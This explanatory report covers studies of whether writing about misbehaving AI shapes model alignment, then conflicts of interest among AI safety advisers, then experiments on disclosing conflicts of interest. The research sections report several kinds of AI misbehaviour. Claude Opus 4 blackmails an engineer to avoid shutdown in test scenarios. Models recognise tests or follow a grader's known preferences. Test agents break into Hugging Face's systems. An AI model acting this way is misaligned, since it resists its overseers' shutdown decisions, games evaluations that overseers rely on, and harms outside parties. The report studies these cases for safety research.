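Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on this question. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

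The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote that question from a passage in AI 2027, the forecast that JD Vance read. It drew on AI 2027, safety researchers' blogs and essays, and podcast interviews to write 2,671 of the questions. For every one of these, there were roughly 2,800 matching synthetic documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions came from an AI safety textbook and had no matching documents.

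The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after post-training. The figures from after post-training are for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last two rows are for extra models that were trained on the misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining.

| What the model read about AI | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
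|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Most AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Misaligned examples in the last 9 per cent | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned examples in the last 1 per cent | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |

The aligned examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The misaligned examples had much less effect when the researchers spread them throughout pretraining, adding six percentage points on the matched questions and nothing on the held-out ones. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so a score of 51 per cent does not show a preference for misbehaviour. The late additions are better evidence of self-fulfilling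 misalignment, because 67 and 74 per cent are well above chance.

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The advantage from aligned examples survived. But the model that had read misaligned examples throughout pretraining gave fewer misaligned answers than the baseline, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. That doesn't explain why a model that read the same kind of documents late did worse than the baseline, and the researchers admit they lack a clear explanation.

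The timing of safety writing in training matters. Papers and blog posts about dangerous AI are scattered through the web text used to train models from the start, which most resembles the condition that ended below the baseline. But developers often save higher-quality text for the last part of pretraining, and that text may include technical research.

### What the experiment leaves open

The filter searched for keywords, and the researchers designed it to catch too much rather than too little. It removed any document that named HAL 9000, OpenAI or a safety organisation, and any that mentioned a robot along with a word such as "dangerous". This took out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and a similar share of the later data. The removed documents included a news report on military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The fall from 45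 to 31 per cent therefore measures the effect of removing science fiction, journalism and machine-learning papers as well as safety research. Measuring the safety researchers' own contribution would require removing only their writing.

Choosing between two printed options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, which models of this size can't do. The synthetic documents closely matched many of the questions, and even the held-out questions covered the same dangers, such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers trained only one model per condition because each cost about $35,000, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between identical runs.

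Better post-training might achieve as much as the added documents did. OLMo 2, a public model of similar size trained without them, gave misaligned answers to 8 per cent of the matched questions and 4 per cent of the held-out ones. Aligned examples also did not protect a model from later damage. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice. The one with aligned examples, for instance, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

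### Tests on larger models

Anthropic has linked the hypothesis to a failure in a commercial model. In a fictional test that the company published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown in up to 96 per cent of trials. The company later wrote on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ..." (Euronews, 2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) present the company's evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* and make a more cautious claim, that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs.

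In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that post-training had shaped a character called Claude and that, outside that character, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers also trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs, and misbehaviour in the tests fell even though the stories were not about blackmail. With a larger set that included documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate dropped from 65 to 19 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, models that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout further training by trial and reward.

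This is good evidence that text about AI can change the behaviour of a large model. It is weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, and nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap in Anthropic's own post-training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and had hardly covered using tools and acting autonomously. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced the misbehaviour almost to zero. Anthropic benefits if people blame the internet for its model's conduct, but its own researchers published this evidence against blaming the internet alone.

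OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on the documents from the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment. This step came between pretraining and the training that improves the model's abilities. In most settings, documents about misbehaving AIs improved the model's conduct about as much as documents about well-behaved ones. Both kinds may mainly teach a model to recognise a choice between aligned and misaligned conduct. If so, much of the effect is not a self-fulfilling forecast.

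A description of bad behaviour may also have a different effect if it comes with an explanation. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues invented a word for a special research setting. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehaved inside that setting and behaved well elsewhere. Then they trained it to give dangerous advice while telling it that it was in the setting. Outside the setting, it gave dangerous advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had not been trained on the documents. In broader tests of misalignment, the figures were 17 and 41 per cent.

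This is relevant to safety research, which usually describes the behaviour it studies as a fault. But the protection was fragile. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, raised the rate of dangerous advice to 51 per cent. The method didn't work on a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. A simpler method that needed no documents did at least as well.

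The effects of small interventions may also fade with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 5 million tokens of documents to make it more compassionate towards animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. Tice and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much text, which might explain why their effect lasted.

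### When a model has read the test

Publishing a test creates a related problem even if it doesn't make models behave worse. A later model may have been trained on the test and on articles explaining which answer the evaluators hoped for. If it behaves well, it may be safe, or it may only have learned how to act in that situation. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This resembles reflexive measurement in people, as when a bank hides its bad loans during an inspection, but a model can learn about the test from the evaluators' own publications.

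Because writing about dangerous AI might change how models behave, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They also found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented dilemmas much like the published ones, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, in which a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, and a developer can cause it deliberately or by accident.

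Models can also act on what they read about how a test is graded. OpenAI trained two copies of a model on documents about a grader and a rival authority. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain feature in computer code and the authority preferred the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. The difference between their outputs showed how closely they followed the grader. Versions from later in a long run of reward-based training followed the grader more. That run included no safety training, and the first features tested were neutral coding-style choices. Still, the result gives evaluators a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how they score a model's conduct.

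### Should researchers publish less?

One researcher who keeps a paper private will hardly change what models learn. Even with about 7.4 million documents about misbehaving AIs spread throughout pretraining, a 6.9-billion-parameter model was no worse than the baseline after post-training. If every safety researcher stopped publishing, the effect would be larger, but models would still learn from novels, films and news stories about dangerous AI.

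The harm of not publishing is easier to see. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Officials paid attention because the story was vivid, though that vividness might also make it a bad example for a model. Because the exercise was published, other developers learned that their models might do the same, and outsiders could question Anthropic's explanation. Tice and colleagues faced the same choice and released their documents, including the misaligned ones. A careless developer could now train on those documents, but other researchers, including OpenAI's, could test the findings.

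Evaluators have a much stronger reason to withhold unused test questions and scoring rules than to withhold findings. An evaluator can publish what a test measures, how many models failed and one or two retired examples, and share the rest privately with other evaluators. Outsiders then have less material for checking the results, so the evaluator should eventually release the old questions and replace them.

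Filtering training data leaves researchers free to publish and puts the work on developers. A broad filter seems a poor choice. When a model was trained on aligned examples, also removing discussion of AI from its training data reduced misaligned answers to the matched questions only from 9 to 7 per cent after post-training. A model without information about misalignment would also be less useful to safety researchers and to officials who ask it about the risks. Tice and colleagues see a better case for removing particular material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Researchers can help by adding a unique string of characters to the tests they publish, but this works only if developers search for the string and exclude the tests.

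Adding better examples has the most experimental support and costs little. The researchers paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of documents, and adding the aligned ones only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining gave nearly the full benefit after post-training. The models' average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. It is less clear which examples to use. Adding classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion helped the small models much less than adding documents about specific dilemmas, but Anthropic's stories did help its larger models. Developers would also need to check the results with tests that don't resemble the added examples, or they could repeat the mistake made with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

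Most authors can therefore reasonably change nothing, but this is a poor policy for developers, who choose the training text and can test its effects. The argument for withholding research would be stronger if removing safety papers, but not science fiction, from a large model's training text made the model behave better after full post-training.

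## How independent are the AI safety researchers who advise governments and companies?

Many people who advise on AI safety work for, have invested in or receive money from an organisation that their advice affects. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could bend the adviser's judgement, but it does not prove bias, although critics sometimes treat it as proof. The conflict can be managed by removing the stake or keeping the adviser out of decisions that affect it. Contracts and official notices can often show that a conflict exists, and sometimes how officials managed it. Showing that the conflict changed the advice is much harder, because nobody can observe what the same adviser would have said without the stake.

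### One scientist in several posts

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, holds more advisory posts than almost anyone else in the field. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) lists them. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review commissioned by the British government. He joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act. He chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and in March 2026 he became co-chair of a United Nations panel on AI. He also founded two research organisations, Mila and LawZero, and the British government has agreed to pay both.

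Mila received a £720,000 contract to deliver the 2025/2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice, ministers appointed Bengio directly, and he set the report's final scope, chose the writers and senior advisers, and managed the drafting. The government needed an outside organisation to employ the writers and other staff, and it chose Mila without inviting rival bids. Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025) dates the decision to 19 May 2025.

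The department argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, and that only a contract with his own organisation could achieve this. The argument has some force, because writers employed by the department would have answered to a government that planned to use their report. By the five tests that separate an independent expert from an adviser, the contract gave the researchers more control over the question, although the government still paid. But it also gave an institute that Bengio founded a financial stake in his reappointment.

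Officials prepared a conflicts assessment, according to the notice. Kahl reports that a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a shortened version. The minister replied that the law requires the government only to confirm that officials made one, and left open whether a summary would follow. The public therefore knows that officials considered conflicts of interest, but not which ones they found or what they did about them.

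LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It leads one of the 60 projects that the Alignment Project funds. In a further Lords question in October 2026, a peer asked how much LawZero had received, what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, what interests board members had declared, and when they had to stand aside. According to Kahl, the minister replied that the grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, covers staff costs and overheads, and goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The minister also said that the board has no role in choosing individual grants, but did not address declarations or standing aside.

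The grant is not unusually large. An equal split of the fund's £27 million among the 60 projects would give each £450,000. Keeping the board out of grant decisions is also a safeguard, but an adviser can favour a project earlier, by helping to decide which kinds of research a fund should support. The institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. Kahl points out that the members could have shaped that call only if officials consulted them beforehand. He raises this as a question for the institute and makes no allegation against Bengio.

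Bengio's organisations benefit if governments worry more about losing control of AI. But he was already warning about this in 2023, two years before he launched LawZero, so its grant can't have caused those warnings. It may still be harder for him to abandon the warning now that he runs an organisation built around it.

Bengio's overlapping posts make it harder to judge how much experts agree. Mila says that several members of its community contributed to the UN panel's first report, published in July 2026. If that report agrees with the one Mila helped to deliver for the British government, a minister shouldn't count them as two wholly separate assessments. Appointments can also build on one another. The British government cited Bengio's place on a UN advisory board as a credential when it appointed him. Kahl notes that outsiders can't tell whether several appointments reflect independent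 judgements or whether later bodies relied on earlier ones.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The UN's *FAQ* explains that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Secretary-General recommended 40. The panel must report every year on AI's non-military opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can choose the subjects of its shorter briefs. The UN doesn't review or approve its findings. In these respects, the panel is closer to an independent expert than to an adviser, and it has more freedom than the IPCC, whose summaries need governments' approval.

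Some members work for companies that the panel's findings could affect. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. According to Kahl, the UN assessed these disclosures before it nominated anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from decisions.

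In July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that outsiders had too little information to judge the independence of the UN Scientific Panel on AI (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They observed that the panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. The report did not give the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

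The panel's rules were unclear partly because governments had not specified them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments failed to agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its procedures. At the IPCC, all member states meet to decide the procedures, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

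Tucker and colleagues stressed that the missing information was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

On 25 September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) that the British newspaper Byline Times had exposed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such a tie can arise through an organisation's early supporters, who in LawZero's case included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million. It isn't obvious which way support from such people would sway an adviser's judgement. An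 investor in Anthropic gains if the company prospers, but Tallinn has also paid for research that treats companies like Anthropic as a danger. The UN's acknowledgement is good evidence that conflicts exist, but not that they changed the panel's findings.

The Umeå researchers came closer to that claim by criticising the panel's choice of subjects. In July they had noted that its emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research of some of its most prominent members. In September, the panel's first brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the brief treated a company's poor security and oversight as a technical fault in its model. They thought ordinary legal liability already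 gave governments enough grounds to act.

The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's summary of the brief, partly supports them. The panel's "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, which is also the problem LawZero wants to solve. But the panel called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. Researchers who have studied a danger for years also tend to notice it in the news, whether or not they have a grant. Records of which other subjects the panel considered, and why it rejected them, would help to separate expertise from self-interest.

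### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It meets nearly all of the five tests for an adviser, since the government it belongs to pays for its work and uses the results. It also depends on AI companies to share their models, which no law requires them to do.

The companies used their control over access early on. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models in 2023, but refused when officials asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights would have allowed deeper tests than typing questions into a chat window. The officials dropped the request because they decided that keeping the companies cooperative was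 more important, and that a chat window was enough for the tests they had planned. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs". He thought this was hard to avoid while access was voluntary, but said the institute would ask again if it needed the weights.

The companies did make one concession to the institute by agreeing not to keep logs of the testing. Some researchers had worried that companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass them.

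Dependence on access therefore limited what the institute could examine, but there is no comparable evidence that it softened what the institute reported. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. An institute that wanted to please the companies would be unlikely to publicise these results. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished results are more or less alarming than the published ones.

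Companies also help to pay for research that the UK AI Security Institute organises. The institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers of its Alignment Project. It has also helped to write some of the commitments it may later judge companies against. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that, within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help with the wording of the companies' 2024 Seoul commitments on safety frameworks.

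### Advisers who change jobs

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic but sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors thought it could soon be worth $900 billion. A stake held throughout could have grown as much as 225-fold, before dilution from later share sales. Hogarth told the New York Times that selling was "expensive" but right. The evidence that an adviser dealt with a financial conflict is strongest in his case, because he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises.

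Irving's ties are harder to remove. He left Google DeepMind for the institute in December 2023. In 2026 he announced that he would leave the institute for family reasons and start a nonprofit research organisation, while continuing to advise the institute. If his nonprofit applied to the Alignment Project for money, he would have a conflict of interest even if he had no say in the decision, because he would be advising the body that runs the fund. He has said nothing to suggest that it will apply.

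Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a subject on which the institute supplied much of the evidence. Her two posts made it easier for technical findings to reach the top of government, but harder for the prime minister to get a second opinion from someone who hadn't helped produce them. She also had to balance caution with growth. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to set up AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract investment in AI.

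Leung left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She remained an adviser as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. The fellowship gives her a second employer, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Hoover's interests conflict with her government work.

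Matt Clifford's case is more contentious. Clifford, an investor rather than a researcher, had been the prime minister's AI adviser. He was chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, when Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that holding both roles was a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed that he could stay, how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve.

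Her last question is the most important. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and both ARIA and Anthropic back the Alignment Project, so Clifford's employers share interests well beyond a few funding decisions. Even if he left the room whenever the board discussed Anthropic, he would still know which technologies ARIA considered promising. Onwurah asked the minister to reply by 18 September and said she would publish the answer. She sets out the conflict convincingly, but her letter contains no evidence that Clifford passed on information or favoured Anthropic.

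### Safety researchers inside companies

A safety researcher employed by an AI company has an obvious conflict of interest as an adviser. The company sets the question, pays the researcher, sees the answer first and can usually stop publication. Staff often own shares as well. Until May 2024, OpenAI's leaving agreements barred former employees from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares, and OpenAI dropped it.

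These agreements could have biased the public record even if every researcher was honest, because they gave former staff a strong financial reason to withhold criticism but not praise.

Sometimes a company doesn't act on its researchers' advice. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who helped to lead the team, resigned in May 2024. He said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing advice that the company had ignored rather than advice distorted by its interests. He soon joined Anthropic, a rival, which is some reason for caution about his account.

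Researchers employed by AI companies sometimes reach findings that are inconvenient for their employers. Anthropic's researchers, for example, linked their model's blackmail partly to gaps in the company's own training.

### Evaluators who need a company's access or money

Outside evaluators are free of many of these pressures, but they still need access to models. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. Access can limit a published finding as much as money can. For example, METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from the October 2026 assessment, so readers could give the conclusion less weight but had no way to check it.

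The best-known dispute over money concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent at best for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

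OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, and it had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch then arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so it could check whether models did worse on those.

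In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent, lower than OpenAI's own result. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, on an earlier set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that it cheated. Epoch published the result even though it embarrassed OpenAI, its client, which counts against the suspicion that Epoch was protecting the company. Epoch had a conflict of interest and at first managed it badly, but nobody has shown that the conflict changed a score.

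Sarma and colleagues recommend more money for evaluation outside the leading AI companies, and argue that forecasters should be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. They say some of this evaluation is already done by organisations such as Epoch, METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and RAND, their own employer. The case for independent evaluators therefore comes partly from people whose organisation would benefit if governments accepted it.

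The market for outside evaluation may soon grow much larger. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If both dates hold, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors would presumably apply.

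An auditor hired by a company has a conflict of interest before the work begins, because the company may choose someone else next time if the audit upsets it. The severity of the conflict depends on whether the auditor can choose what to examine, whether the company can dismiss the auditor after a bad report, and who else can read that report.

### Which conflicts changed the advice?

| Case | Conflict or dependence | How people managed it | Known effect on the work |
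|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Mila's contract | Shown in the official notice | Officials made an assessment but did not publish it | None |
| Bengio and LawZero's grant | Confirmed by a minister, according to Kahl | The advisory board does not choose grants; the answer on declarations is missing | None |
| UN panel | Acknowledged by the UN, according to Ahmed | Members must disclose their interests | Critics see a bias in the choice of subjects, but its cause is unknown |
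| Hogarth and Anthropic | Acknowledged by Hogarth | He sold his stake | None |
| Clifford and Anthropic | Set out in Onwurah's letter | Onwurah asked the minister to explain | None |
| AI Security Institute's access | Described by Irving and TIME | Companies agreed not to log tests | Officials dropped their request for model weights |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Disclosed by METR | METR told readers about the removals | Readers could not see most of the best evidence |
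| Epoch and OpenAI's money | Admitted by Epoch | Late disclosure, then 50 withheld solutions | None on scores |

In the two clearest cases, researchers depended on a company for access, which let the company limit what they could study or publish. Neither case shows that a researcher reported something they believed to be false.

Documents that might contain evidence about personal stakes are often private, so the lack of such evidence provides limited reassurance. If the UN published its members' declarations of interest and a record of their disagreements, outsiders could check whether members with company ties tended to take the companies' side. Researchers could also give the same test results to experts with and without company ties and compare their ratings of the danger. Any difference might not be due to money, because people who already trust a company are more likely to work there.

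### Is expertise too scarce to exclude people with ties?

Defenders of these arrangements argue that governments would lose expertise they need if they excluded everyone with a tie to an AI company. Very few people have trained a leading model, and most of them work for AI companies. Irving and Leung brought experience from DeepMind and OpenAI that the British government would have struggled to find elsewhere. The AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work there. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also pointed out that an international review relying on peer-reviewed research will miss the most current evidence, because AI companies keep it private.

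This is a good argument for consulting people with ties, but a weaker one for giving them control. The UN could be selective because it had about 65 applicants for every place on its panel, though probably only a small share of them knew how companies train their largest models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. It would have allowed up to three people with industry ties on each working group. Such a panel could learn what company researchers know without letting them choose its subjects or approve its conclusions.

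Irving's experience suggests another reason for doing this. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted should happen inside AI companies, because they have better access to the most advanced models. He now calls that "a bad take". He writes that some work does need a company's access, but that company researchers easily come to think only this work matters, partly because of culture and "groupthink". Irving was starting an independent research organisation when he wrote this, so the conclusion suits him. But he was criticising his own past judgement, and nothing in his account suggests that money had influenced it. If he is right, selling shares would not be enough to remove the bias.

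The British government also appealed to scarcity to justify choosing Mila, which it called a global leader in AI safety research with the world's largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning. That may well justify the contract, but it doesn't affect whether the government could have published a summary of the conflicts assessment.

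## Which safeguards protect advice, and what do they cost?

Governments usually ask advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. Virtually all policies on such conflicts include disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure costs little and lets a government keep experts it would struggle to replace. It does not prevent reflexivity, because a warning about a weak bank can cause a run even if every depositor knows who paid for the warning. Experiments suggest that disclosure can also make a conflict of interest more harmful.

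### Disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to guess the value of coins in jars. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The 147 participants acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

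Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. A note in large bold type warned some of their estimators about this conflict, while the others did not know about it. All the advisers also wrote down their own best estimates and earned a bonus if these were accurate, so the researchers could measure how much each adviser exaggerated.

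| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. It seems to have made estimators a little more sceptical, since the gap between the advisers' suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions had risen by $4. The average guess under disclosure almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16. But individual guesses were further off than when the conflict was hidden, some too high and some too low.

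Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why warning people about an adviser's bias may make the advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and also found that people discount biased advice better when they see it next to unbiased advice.

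One weakness of the coin experiment is that participants tended to undervalue the jars. Even honest advice was $1.68 too low on average, so a little exaggeration could bring it closer to the truth. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people either estimated house prices or advised those who did. The advisers had better information about local prices, kept the same partner for four houses, and wrote out any disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Honest advisers suggested about $204,000, those who hid a conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed one suggested $255,000.

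Later findings on disclosure are more favourable. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that experiments have had mixed results, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm in some of them. They doubt that the favourable results apply to real settings, because disclosure worked best when experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. In 2014, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found a more practical benefit. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, requiring them to disclose it led more of them to decline.

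A minister who learns that an adviser owns shares in an AI company still doesn't know whether the adviser's risk estimate is five percentage points too low or exactly right. Disclosure is more useful to someone who can act on it, for example by asking the adviser to sell the shares or by hiring a second adviser.

### Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Don Moore, who helped run the coin experiment, argues for eliminating conflicts of interest rather than just disclosing them. An adviser can stay out of particular decisions (recusal), sell an investment (divestment), or wait a set time before moving between a government post and a company it affects (a cooling-off period). These measures address only conflicts of interest.

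Recusal protects advice only to the extent that it is enforced. In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At least one participant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of committee members stood aside. They found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and how people voted, but excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any vote. That is reassuring, though vote counts can't show whether members with conflicts persuaded the others during the discussion.

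In AI, strict recusal could exclude the people who know the most. An employee of a leading AI company would have to leave almost every discussion of advanced models, because even a rule that burdens only a rival helps the employer.

Advisers can remove a financial stake completely by selling it, as Ian Hogarth did with his shares in Anthropic. Not everyone can, since private companies often restrict when staff may sell. Organisations can also give up a stake. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients, so they had a reason not to upset them. After the energy company Enron collapsed, American law barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. The outside auditors whom AI companies have promised to hire will have the same reason not to upset their clients if they can also sell them advice.

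A cooling-off period makes it harder for officials to go easy on a future employer or to sell their contacts. There is good evidence that these contacts are valuable. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office.

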